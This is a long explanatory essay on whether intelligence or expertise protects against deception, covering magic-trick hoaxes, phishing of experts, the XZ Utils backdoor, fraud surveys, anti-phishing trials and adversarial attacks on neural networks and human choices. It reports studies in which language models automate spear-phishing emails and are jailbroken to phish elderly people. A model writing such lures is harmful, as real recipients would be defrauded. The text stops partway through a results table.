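Project Alpha deceived researchers about the subject they were studying. In 1979 Washington University in St. Louis opened a laboratory for research on psychic powers, with $500,000 from the aircraft executive James McDonnell. The physicist Peter Phillips directed it. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*, about 300 people applied to be tested and the laboratory selected two, Michael Edwards and Steve Shaw. Both were young magicians working with James Randi, a fellow magician known for exposing fake psychics.

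The tests lasted more than 120 hours according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), and more than 160 according to the Skeptic's Dictionary. The methods were simple. Edwards bent keys when nobody was watching. Once, he had to describe a picture in a stapled envelope, and the researchers let him take the envelope into a room alone. He pulled out the staples, looked at the picture and put the staples back, except for one he had dropped and could not find in the dark. So he announced what the picture was and tore the envelope open himself before anyone could count the staples, and the researchers recorded a success.

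Phillips told the *Post* that at one point he had been "80 percent sure" that the powers were real. He knew how to run an experiment, but a physicist's usual problems are random error and faulty instruments, neither of which depends on whether the experimenter is watching. Repetition, which reduces random error, gives a cheat more opportunities. When the conditions were too strict for a trick, the conjurors could complain of "bad vibrations" and ask to be excused, so they had some control over which tests the laboratory counted. They also reportedly got the feedback an attacker needs by studying the laboratory's own videotapes to find out which movements the camera had caught.

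The researchers had plenty of warning. At the start, Randi sent Phillips a list of precautions, such as putting out only one object at a time and never letting the subjects change the procedure. He also offered to watch the tests at his own expense, but Phillips replied that he could manage without him. The table was often covered with spoons and keys with paper tags on loops of string, and Edwards and Shaw swapped the tags so that an object seemed to have changed shape since it was measured. Randi sent 22 letters in all to the people he was deceiving. He also says that he told Edwards and Shaw to confess if anyone asked them directly whether they were faking, and that nobody asked. The university disputed this.

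The researchers changed their methods in the summer of 1981, after discussing their results with Randi and hearing a rumour that the two men were tricksters. Storm and Phillips (2015), in *The Project Alpha Papers*, report that the laboratory then ran experiments under strict controls, saw no psychic effects and stopped testing the two men in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax the following January. To stop being fooled, the staff needed to suspect cheating and adopt a procedure that left no room for it. They didn't need to become more intelligent or better at spotting sleight of hand, although a new principal researcher did take charge of the later experiments. Because the suspicion and the procedure came at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed.

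Storm and Phillips complain that Randi and most reporters dwelt on the early mistakes and ignored the later experiments. They have a point, since the laboratory's one paper on the early tests reported only what "apparently" happened, although the researchers added those qualifications after talking to Randi. Phillips said he felt "exhilarated", not foolish, because he had published no wrong conclusion. So the conjurors found a serious weakness in the researchers' methods but did little lasting harm to the scientific record. They did more harm to reputations, and Phillips objects that Randi lied to honest people and exposed them to ridicule.

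The CIA document that reprints the *Post* report, a government memo from March 1983, sides with the laboratory. Its writer had a stake in the matter, because the memo defends a secret government programme that studied supposed psychic viewing of distant places. One reason it gives for trusting the programme's results is that the subjects had worked with the researchers for a long time and had "extremely high ethical standards", but Phillips had also trusted his subjects completely.

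### The security specialist who entered his password

Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their personal data has leaked, and discusses scams on the radio most Monday mornings. In March 2025 he received an email that appeared to come from Mailchimp, the company he used to send his newsletter. The sender claimed that Hunt could no longer send the newsletter. He followed the link, entered his password and then a one-time code, and the page froze. Moments later he realised he had been tricked. He logged in to the real site and changed his password, but an automated program had already copied his mailing list of about 16,000 records.

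Hunt published his first account, *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, 34 minutes after the phishing email arrived. He had spotted many similar messages before. The day before, he had spent a couple of hours with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discussing how to promote passkeys, a replacement for passwords that resists phishing. He gives several reasons why neither his experience nor his knowledge protected him.

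He was in London, jet-lagged and very tired. The message was also well judged, since it worried him a little without threatening disaster. An extreme threat would have been a familiar warning sign, as an enormous return would have been for Greenspan.

Hunt did get a clear warning when his password manager did not fill in his password. A password manager stores each password with its site's address and will not fill it in at a different address. But many companies use one address for registration and another for logging in, so Hunt had often seen this happen when nothing was wrong and had learned to ignore it. Mailchimp also made him log in on every visit, so another request did not surprise him. He first read the message on a phone that hid the sender's address. On his computer the address was obviously wrong, but by then he had decided to log in and did not notice it.

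Hunt doubts that anyone singled him out, and another website owner told him of receiving the same email. If he is right, the attackers did not know that he was tired. They did not need to, because someone who sends the same message to thousands of people will reach some of them at a bad moment. This is a random search over people and moments, and it works because each email costs almost nothing to send.

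The one-time code did not protect Hunt because he could type it into a fake page as easily as a password. A passkey or physical security key works only with the genuine site, so his security would not have depended on noticing the wrong address while he was tired. Hunt points out that the same message could not have worked against the accounts on which he already used such a key.

### Winning the trust of software maintainers

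Anyone may read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it. A maintainer decides which changes to accept, and millions of computers may then run them. Maintainers are usually skilled programmers, but many are unpaid and work alone.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin maintained it in his spare time. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements in late 2021. In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to let someone else help. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a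 hidden backdoor that let an outsider take control of computers running it.

The attack followed the stages of a confidence trick, but took more than two years. Jia Tan gained trust by doing real work, and the complaints put Collin under pressure. The accounts that complained had almost no other online history, so many investigators suspect they were part of the same operation. Nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

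Collin could judge whether a code change was good, and most of Jia Tan's were. He also had to judge whether someone who had been helpful for two years would remain so. A good record is useful evidence about most people, but it is almost worthless against someone who is behaving well to gain access, because their record looks exactly like an honest person's until the attack. Madoff's investors made a similar inference from years of steady payments. In both cases, the good results measured average-case performance, and the attacker chose when they would end.

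Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. Most of the stable versions of Linux that companies rely on had not yet adopted the altered release. The attacker had deceived the maintainer but is not known to have done much harm.

In September 2025, thieves used a single email to take over an account on npm, the main service from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. The account belonged to Josh Junon, who maintained several of the most popular packages. The email seemed to come from npm's support staff and told him to update his security settings within a couple of days or lose access. He complied, and the thieves used his account to publish altered versions of 18 packages, which together normally had more than two billion downloads a week. The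 added code was meant to divert cryptocurrency payments. Other programmers noticed within hours, and the reported thefts were tiny compared with the number of downloads. Junon apologised publicly and said he had been having a stressful week. Like Hunt, he knew the subject well but made a mistake on a bad day, when he answered a routine-looking request from a company he used.

Some targets refuse: during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in August 2026, a maintainer rejected malicious code.

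### What chosen cases cannot show

These cases refute the claim that knowledge makes a person impossible to deceive, but they can't show how often experts are deceived or whether they are deceived less often than other people. People tell these stories because the victims were experts. Hunt wrote about the one message that worked, not each of the many he deleted, and a maintainer who ignores a suspicious email seldom publishes a report about it.

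Suppose that a person falls for any given phishing message with probability *p*. If each message is an independent test, the chance of falling for at least one of *n* messages is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose an expert falls for one message in 1,000 and someone else falls for one in 50. The expert has a 63% chance of being deceived at least once in 1,000 messages, and the other person reaches about the same chance after 50. Both will probably be deceived eventually, so anecdotes alone would not show that the expert is twenty times harder to deceive.

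Unreported cases, on the other hand, can make experts seem less susceptible than they are. Stajano and Wilson point out that some victims never come forward because they did something illegal or embarrassing themselves. Experts may also keep quiet to protect their reputations. Fraud surveys and trials of anti-phishing training come closer than reported cases to measuring how often people are deceived.

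### Experiments with phishing messages

A researcher who sends the messages knows how many failed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, with 101 participants in four groups. (Spear phishing is phishing with messages tailored to the recipient.) They counted how many people clicked on a link in the email they received:

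| Who wrote the message | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|
| Control: arbitrary phishing emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| Language model, fully automated | 54% |
| Language model with human help | 56% |

The automated system looked up public information about each participant and then wrote the email. The researchers judged this information accurate and useful for 88% of participants and wrong for 4%.

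If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 25 people, and a result of 54% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a large difference between the human experts and the language model. The gap between both of them and the control group is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the control emails were also not tailored to their recipients, so the gap does not show that the language model wrote more persuasively than the people who wrote those emails.

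*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) found a different ranking in an earlier experiment with 112 participants. Between 69 and 79% of people clicked on emails that people wrote by hand using a set of rules about common mental shortcuts, compared with 30 to 44% for emails written by GPT-4 and 19 to 28% for generic phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues treat the later result as a sign that language models had improved. That is probably part of the explanation, but the participants and the messages also differed, and even the control groups clicked at different rates.

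In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen tested emails written by language models on 108 older volunteers and reported that 11% fell for them. The messages and procedures differed from those in the 2024 study, so this result does not show that older people are more careful than the 2024 participants.

A click is also a much smaller mistake than Hunt's. He lost his mailing list because he then entered a password and a code, and the 2024 experiments did not measure how many people would have done the same. None of the three set out to test security specialists, so they do not measure the rate for people like him.

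## Whether more intelligent people are harder to deceive

If intelligence protects against deception, the same message should fool people with high intelligence test scores less often than people with low scores. The large studies do not quite test this. Some measure intelligence but examine reasoning errors that people make without being deceived by anyone. Others record real frauds but measure education, income or financial knowledge, which are imperfect stand-ins for intelligence.

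### Reasoning errors and test scores

Deceivers can exploit some well-known reasoning errors. Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it, so a salesman can make a bad price look good by first naming a worse one. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to keep paying because of what one has already paid, so a fraudster can ask a victim for one more fee to release money that does not exist.

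In seven studies of university students, Stanovich and West (2008, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*) compared such errors with cognitive ability, measured by scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Many of the errors were uncorrelated with ability, including anchoring, the sunk-cost effect, framing effects (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) and base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is).

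This result depends on how researchers test people. To measure a framing effect, they can show everyone both versions of a problem, such as a treatment described as saving 200 of 600 patients and as letting 400 die. A clever participant may notice that the two are the same and answer consistently. Researchers can also show each person only one version and compare the two groups. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that several of the classic errors are quite independent of intelligence in this second design. That design is also closer to real deception, because a deceiver shows the victim only the version that helps the deception.

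Stanovich and West explain the pattern by arguing that, to avoid an error, a person must know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and hold back the tempting answer long enough to work out a better one. Intelligence helps mostly with the last step. It helps much less when the person never notices a problem, and con artists try to keep their victims from noticing.

In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able students were better at avoiding some errors, such as accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) cites several studies in which tests of rational thinking correlated positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

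University samples also make correlations look smaller, because students differ less in ability than the general public. If the true correlation in the public were 0.30 and students' scores were only 60% as spread out, the correlation among students would be about 0.19. That reduction could hide a modest relationship, but not a strong one. The evidence is clearer for myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side. Stanovich's group found this bias on 15 political and social questions, and it was no smaller in the more able half of a large group of students on any of them.

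### Knowing about bias in other people

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) studied the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that biases affect other people more than oneself. In two studies, they described several classic biases to students and asked them how prone they and other people were to each. Students with higher cognitive ability had blind spots that were no smaller and, if anything, slightly larger. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

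The *New Yorker* covered this work under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". An online comment, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that West and colleagues did not find that intelligent people are more biased. The researchers stated twice that most biases are less common among more able people, and described the blind spot as an exception.

A blind spot could make people easier to deceive if those who think they are hard to fool take fewer precautions, but West and colleagues did not test this. Their measure would also count people as having a blind spot if they correctly said they were less biased than average.

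### Telling true headlines from false ones

Studies of false news come closer to deception, since someone usually wrote the false story to be believed. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, combined the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true and were right 68% of the time.

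A person can score well on false headlines just by calling everything false. Sultan and colleagues therefore separated the ability to tell true from false from the tendency to answer "true" or "false". They measured the ability by *d′*, the average gap between how true the true headlines seem and how true the false ones seem, in standard deviations. For someone who doesn't lean either way,

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right),$$

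where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone with a *d′* of zero is guessing and gets 50%. The average was 1.19, which gives about 72% for a typical person and a typical headline. (The actual average was lower because both people and headlines varied.)

The table compares people one standard deviation below average on each characteristic with people one standard deviation above. The accuracies come from putting the published effects into the formula.

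| Characteristic | Difference in *d′* | Approximate accuracy, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic thinking | 0.66 | 67% to 78% |
| Age | 0.38 | 69% to 75% |
| Formal education | 0.07 | 72% to 73% |

Education had almost no effect, and Sultan and colleagues do not consider it reliably different from zero. More educated people were also slightly more inclined to call any headline true. Analytic thinking made a larger difference than age or education. But the analysis included all the characteristics together, so it compared people with different amounts of education and the same analytic-thinking score. If education works by improving analytic thinking, this comparison would miss the benefit. Eight of the 31 studies had no analytic-thinking scores, so the researchers filled in the average.

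The measure of analytic thinking was the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out what the ball costs. Many answer 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The question is a small adversarial input, since its author chose the numbers to make a wrong answer tempting. The test partly measures intelligence, but it also measures whether people check an answer that feels right. So the result may show that people who resist one kind of trick also resist another, rather than that intelligence protects them. Sultan and colleagues say it is unclear exactly what the test measures.

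People were more likely to judge a headline true if it agreed with their politics, whether or not it was true. This effect was slightly stronger in more analytic thinkers, perhaps because they use their reasoning to defend what they already believe. But the published effects imply that they would still believe fewer false headlines, whichever side the headlines favored. A false headline that agreed with their politics would convince about 23% of more analytic people and 39% of less analytic people. One that favored the other side would convince about 15% and 33%.

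The other feature was familiarity. People were much more likely to believe a headline they thought they had seen before. Only six of the experiments measured this, but Sultan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the effect at different levels of cognitive ability. An attacker can make a claim familiar by repeating it.

### Who loses money to fraud

In surveys of fraud victims, the answer depends on the kind of fraud. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, commissioned telephone interviews in 2010 with 723 victims and 1,509 members of the general public. Investment victims were more likely than the public to be men, to have some college education and to earn at least $50,000. Lottery victims were less likely to have a college education or to earn that much. AARP's *Survey identifies common traits in victims of investment fraud* (2017) describes the typical investment victim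 in earlier surveys as an older, financially literate man.

According to DeLiema (2018), a 2006 study found that investment-fraud victims scored higher than non-victims on questions about finance. But a 1997 survey found that older, less educated, single and poor consumers were more vulnerable.

Financial knowledge probably doesn't make people easier to deceive. It is more likely that people with money to invest hear more fraudulent offers. Suppose that wealthier people are half as likely to yield to any one attempt, but fraudsters approach them three times as often:

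| Group | Attempts per person | Chance of yielding to each | Successful frauds per 1,000 people | Share deceived at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthier people | 30 | 1% | 300 | 26% |
| Everyone else | 10 | 2% | 200 | 18% |

The number of frauds people suffer is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If wealthy people were harder to deceive but targeted much more often, they could still suffer one and a half times as many frauds as others. A survey that counted only victims would then suggest that wealth makes people gullible. Researchers also have to count failed attempts to find out who is harder to deceive.

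*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) partly solved this problem by surveying only people who had encountered a scam. The survey covered more than 1,400 Americans and Canadians who had reported one to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The foundation of FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, helped run it. FINRA's *These Behaviors Make You a Scam Target* reports that nearly half did not engage with the fraudster, 30% engaged but lost nothing, and 23% lost money. People who had low financial literacy or were socially isolated were more likely to lose money.

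This is the opposite of the 2006 result. Exposure could explain the difference, because the 2006 study compared victims with people who may never have received a fraudulent offer. But exposure may not be the whole explanation, because the 2006 study looked at investors and the later one covered many kinds of scam.

How people encountered the scam also mattered. ThinkAdvisor's *Who Gets Scammed, Who Doesn't?* (2019) reports that 53% of those who encountered one on social media lost money, as did 50% of those who encountered one on a website. These rates are probably too high for the public as a whole, because someone who scrolls past a fake advertisement is unlikely to notice that it was a scam, let alone report it. However, frauds that victims never detect also go unreported, which has the opposite effect on the rates.

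Exposure also depends on people's own habits. In a survey of 905 fraud victims identified by the US Postal Inspection Service, those who answered calls from unknown numbers or entered sweepstakes had suffered more frauds (InvestmentNews, *Loneliness, risk-taking makes older Americans prime fraud targets, Finra says*, 2025). People who never answer the phone are hard to deceive by phone, even if their judgement is poor.

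### Age and cognitive decline

Studies of older people can follow the same person as their abilities change. Patricia Boyle and colleagues (2019) gave 935 older Americans without dementia a short questionnaire about scams, which asked, for example, whether they listen to telemarketers. The researchers followed the participants for an average of about six years. Each one-point drop in scam awareness was associated with about 1.6 times the risk of Alzheimer's dementia. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for general cognitive ability at the start, so the questionnaire captured something that the cognitive tests missed. But it measured attitudes and habits, not whether participants had actually fallen for scams.

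Lei Yu, Boyle and colleagues (2023) tested behaviour by posing as a government agency and contacting 644 older people by post, email and telephone, so everyone had a similar exposure to the deception. About two-thirds did not respond, about 15% responded but were sceptical, and about 16% responded without showing any scepticism. The sceptical responders had the highest cognitive scores and the most financial knowledge, and the unsceptical ones had the lowest awareness of scams.

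The pattern suggests that ability helps people question a fraudster once they are talking to one, but that many people avoid the fraud by not responding, which protects them without any need to judge the story. Sultan and colleagues found that older people were better than younger people at judging headlines, so older people should not be assumed to be easy to deceive in general. However, older people who join online experiments may be unusually comfortable with computers, and people with serious cognitive decline rarely take part.

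### What anti-phishing training achieves

Like the phishing experiments described earlier, trials of anti-phishing training count failed attempts as well as successful ones. They test whether knowledge protects people, not whether intelligence does. Usually, an employer sends staff harmless imitation phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Staff received one message a month for eight months. At the start, the hospital randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. Averaged over the ten messages, 1.7 percentage points fewer of the trained staff clicked. The choice of message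 made a far larger difference:

| Subject of the message | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the login message by about two-thirds but had no measurable effect on clicks on the vacation message. Trained staff clicked on the vacation message more than twenty times as often as on the login message. All employees also had to take a longer security course every year, and those who had finished it recently clicked about as often as those who had finished long before.

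The advice may have failed because few people read it. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Staff who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others who had been offered one. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a page of plain text did not improve, and carefulness should have lowered their odds too.

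By the end of the trial, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, the average employee received about 7.5 messages, and people clicked on 12.7% of them. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 64% would have clicked at least once. The actual figure is lower because some people clicked repeatedly while others resisted, but it is too close to 64% for a small gullible minority to account for most of the clicks.

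*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of imitation phishing sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. Most of this gap reflected stable differences between people rather than an effect of the earlier click, so some people are consistently harder to deceive by email. The university's logs recorded people's role and time in the job but not their intelligence, so the study cannot show whether intelligence explains these differences. People whose work involves opening many attachments may click more often for that reason alone.

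*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a later trial of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology company, found no benefit from training. About half the employees watched video lectures, almost all the rest watched the lectures and practised on sample emails, and a small control group received no training. Everyone then received one imitation phishing message. The click rate was 10.6% after lectures alone, 10.4% after lectures with practice, and 9.8% in the control group. The difficulty of the message again made more difference than training, with 7.0% clicking on messages the company's security staff had rated easy to detect and 15.0% on those rated hard.

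The control group had only 462 people, so its click rate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. The results also suggest that training reduced clicks on the hardest messages by nine or ten points while increasing clicks on the easy ones. Rozema and Davis treat this pattern as not statistically significant, although their p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Another trial with a larger control group is needed to test whether the pattern is real.

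Training may help partly by reminding people that phishing exists. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study by Daniele Lain's group, was designed to separate what people learn from the effects of reminders and possible penalties. According to Ho and colleagues, employees who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. A reminder can prompt people to look for a problem, which is the step where intelligence helps least in Stanovich and West's account.

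Rozema and Davis also found that for roughly half of the messages they analysed, an employee reported the email as suspicious before anyone clicked. If the security team acts fast enough, it can remove the message from everyone's inbox and protect people who would have clicked. The typical lead was only about half an hour, so a person reading reports once a day would be too slow. An automatic system would let one suspicious early reader protect all the others, any one of whom could otherwise give the attacker the click they need.

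### Fixed messages and chosen messages

In nearly all these tests, the researchers prepared the material in advance and gave it to everyone, so the tests measured average-case performance, not worst-case robustness.

A difference between two people on such a test can disappear when an attacker can choose the message for each person. Suppose that one employee would click on one of ten possible messages and another would click on three. A randomly chosen message is three times as likely to deceive the second employee. But an attacker who can find out which messages work on each of them will deceive both every time, although the first employee's caution makes the search longer.

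Even an attacker who knows nothing about individual targets can do better than average by choosing the most effective message. In San Diego, 30.8% of recipients clicked on the vacation message, compared with an average of 12.7% across all messages. Studies that measure the benefits of analytic thinking or training therefore show how much they help against typical lures, and they may help less, or not at all, against an attacker who adapts. But the longer search may still protect someone in practice.

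### Whether people are gullible at all

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people evolved a set of abilities that guard them against false information. They reasoned that speakers can often gain by misleading listeners, and that listeners who believed everything would lose so much that they would do better to stop listening. Speaking would then become useless. Since people still communicate, listeners must benefit on balance, which requires some way of filtering what they hear. They think people judge both the source (whether the speaker is competent and means well) and the content (whether the claim fits what they already know). Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before.

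In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier argues that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns change far fewer minds than people suppose, and that rejecting true claims is a more common mistake than accepting false ones. He also disputes the idea that less capable thinkers are more gullible. On his account, people who cannot evaluate a message fall back on their existing beliefs, which makes them stubborn.

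Some of the evidence supports Mercier. In the 31 news experiments, people showed no overall tendency to believe and identified false headlines about as accurately as true ones. In San Diego, staff ignored about 87% of the phishing messages. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that people who had to judge headlines quickly became worse at telling true from false, but no more inclined to believe. This fits Mercier's claim that overloaded people do not become credulous, though the participants did not become more stubborn either. Analytic thinkers kept their advantage under time pressure.

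However, the argument from evolution concerns average-case performance. Listening has to benefit people on balance, but a skilled attacker might still be able to find messages that would deceive any given person.

If Sperber and Mercier are right, resistance to deception is partly a capacity of its own, shaped by long exposure to deceivers. It should work best against kinds of deception that people have met before, using the cues available then, such as a speaker's reputation and behaviour over time. A phishing email contains few of these cues, and the sender can forge them. A very intelligent mind that had never dealt with deceivers might lack the capacity altogether, so robustness would be partly separate from intelligence. The two cannot be completely separate, because checking a claim against what one knows is a form of reasoning. This may be why analytic thinkers are better at judging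 headlines.

Exposure to a phishing tactic may help people resist it. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of one company for 12 months, and anyone who fell for a test message had to take training. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) reports that messages based on urgency or authority had become relatively ineffective, while appeals to helpfulness worked best. The researchers think this is because employees had seen the first two tactics many times, in both real attacks and tests. The resistance seems to be specific to tactics that people recognise, so an attacker can get around it by choosing another tactic. Content also mattered in the study by Hydari and colleagues, where people who had clicked on one message were especially likely to click again when the next used similar persuasion.

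Nobody has yet compared people of equal intelligence who differ greatly in how often others have tried to deceive them. The phishing trials varied exposure only by a few emails and some advice that most people closed within seconds, so they are a weak test of an ability that may take years of dealing with dishonest people to develop.

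## What an attacker can learn about a human target

People may seem robust partly because attackers can find out little about them. If so, they will become easier to fool as attackers learn more, even if people themselves don't change.

### A person and a deployed model as targets

The table compares a person with a deployed model, meaning one that its developer has released for others to use.

| | A person | A deployed model |
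|---|---|---|
| White-box access | None | Complete if the developer has published the parameters, otherwise only for the developer |
| Number of attempts | A few, before the person gets suspicious or stops replying | Often thousands or more, unless the operator blocks the attacker |
| Resetting after a failure | The person remembers the failed attempt | The attacker can usually start a new session with no trace of the last one |
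| Identical copies to practise on | None, although other people are similar | Every copy has the same parameters |
| Randomness of response | Answers vary, and the attacker cannot repeat a question under the same conditions | Little or none in many systems, and the attacker can repeat an input and average the answers |
| Freedom to delay, refuse or consult others | A person can wait, hang up or ask a colleague | The model may refuse, but usually answers at once and consults others only if its developer has arranged it |

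Identical copies also help the defender. A developer who fixes an error can update every copy, while a person who learns from a scam protects only themselves and whoever they tell.

The limit on attempts matters much less to an attacker who doesn't care which person falls for the attack, as was probably true of whoever sent the email that deceived Troy Hunt.

Access to a network's parameters can't explain the whole difference in susceptibility between people and networks. Veerabadran and colleagues found that faint perturbations swayed a network far more than people, even though the attackers could inspect neither target. The comparison was still uneven, because the attackers used surrogate neural networks to create the perturbations, and these resembled the target network much more than they resembled people.

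### Noise, smoothing and a moving eye

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied how this noise affects adversarial attacks. They replaced the first layers of a ResNet-50 with a model of the primary visual cortex, using filters and noise fitted to recordings from primates. They then made 50 slightly altered versions of each of 100 photographs and tracked the network's responses from layer to layer.

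The responses to the 50 altered versions stayed close together in an adversarially trained network but spread out in the noisy network. The noise also spread out the responses to a single unaltered photograph, and for small perturbations the two sets of responses overlapped. Later layers then had little basis for treating the altered photograph differently. This protection works only while the effect of the perturbation is small compared with the noise. Too much noise lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, because it also blurs the differences between real objects.

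Noise could also protect a network by giving the attacker unreliable gradients. To counter this, Dapello and colleagues averaged several noisy gradients at each step of the attack. They also trained speech-recognition networks with noise, then switched it off before attacking them, which gave the attacker exact gradients. These networks were still more robust than networks trained without noise, so part of the benefit was true robustness. Keeping the noise on during the attack made the networks even more robust.

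An attacker who has to probe a brain from outside faces a much bigger problem with noise. Suppose that changing one pixel value shifts a neuron's average response by δ, and that the noise has a standard deviation of σ. After *n* presentations, the ratio of the shift to the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

If δ is a tenth of σ, the attacker needs 400 presentations to raise this ratio to 2, about the level at which they could be confident that the shift was real. Repeating this for all 150,528 values in a small colour picture would take about 60 million presentations, or nearly two years at one per second. With white-box access to a network, an attacker can get the whole gradient from one calculation. A damaging perturbation may still exist however hard it is to find by repeated presentations, and a noisy brain could be vulnerable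 to one that the attacker found in some other way.

The retina may also remove some perturbations before they reach the brain. Its gap junctions are channels that let electric current flow directly between neighbouring cells. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel, with the equation

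$$c_m\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_L(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j-V_i)+I_i.$$

Here *Vᵢ* is the voltage of cell *i*, *Iᵢ* is the current that light produces in it, and *c*ₘ, *g*_L and *E*_L describe its membrane. The sum over neighbouring cells pulls each cell's voltage towards theirs, so a change to one isolated pixel mostly leaks away, while a change across a whole region remains.

The researchers put this filter in front of three convolutional networks and attacked them with the standard many-step gradient procedure. The networks labelled 44 to 68% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with about 10% when simpler methods such as JPEG compression replaced the filter. Training on pictures with random black and white specks raised accuracy to 69 to 85%, close to the baseline of about 89%.

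These figures probably overstate the true robustness. A many-step attack is normally stronger than a one-step attack, and it did more damage to the undefended networks. But after the training with specks, it did less damage than the one-step attack to two of the three filtered networks. ResNet-50, for example, scored 83% under the many-step attack and 76% under the one-step attack. The longer search probably went in the wrong direction. Yue and colleagues also found that the filter's advantages disappeared if they let gradients pass through it during training, which they attribute to the opportunity this gives an attacker. The smoothing may remove some harmful detail, but some of the apparent protection seems to come from hiding the gradient.

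Coarse peripheral vision and eye movements create other obstacles. Peripheral vision is blurred, so faint, fine-grained changes away from the centre of gaze have little effect, even if the attacker knows about the blur. This is true robustness to those changes. Eye movements mainly create uncertainty, because the gaze moves several times a second and each movement brings a different part of the picture into sharp focus. An attacker who doesn't know where a viewer will look needs a perturbation that works across many fixations. One way to search for such a perturbation is to shift the picture during the attack, as Veerabadran's group did. It isn't clear how much either feature protects people.

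To distinguish robustness from an attacker's lack of information, researchers can give the attacker more information without raising the perturbation budget. Guo and colleagues did this with monkey neurons and found that at least some of the neurons' apparent robustness came from the attackers knowing too little about them.

### An attack trained on a model of human choices

An attacker can also improve a model of people without recording brain activity. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used only records of people's choices in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

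They first collected choices from people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and trained a small recurrent neural network to predict each next choice. A recurrent network keeps an internal state that it updates after every choice, so its predictions can depend on everything the person has done so far. Training adjusted the network's parameters Θ to minimise

$$L(\Theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi^{n}_{t}(a^{n}_{t}),$$

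where *a* is the choice that person *n* actually made on trial *t*, and π is the probability that the network had given to that choice. The loss is low when the network gives high probabilities to what people really do.

They then kept this surrogate fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program against it. The program tried actions and learned to repeat those that earned reward, which it received when the surrogate behaved as the attacker wanted. For the first task, the researchers compared 18 versions of the program and trained each for up to 900,000 rounds. If each round had needed one human choice, training a single version would have required up to 9,000 people making 100 choices each. With the surrogate, the program could train without a large number of people and without making anyone suspicious.

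Finally, they ran the trained attacking program on new people. In two of the three tasks, the surrogate tracked each person's choices, and the program based each action on the surrogate's internal state.

| Task | People used to fit the surrogate | People attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
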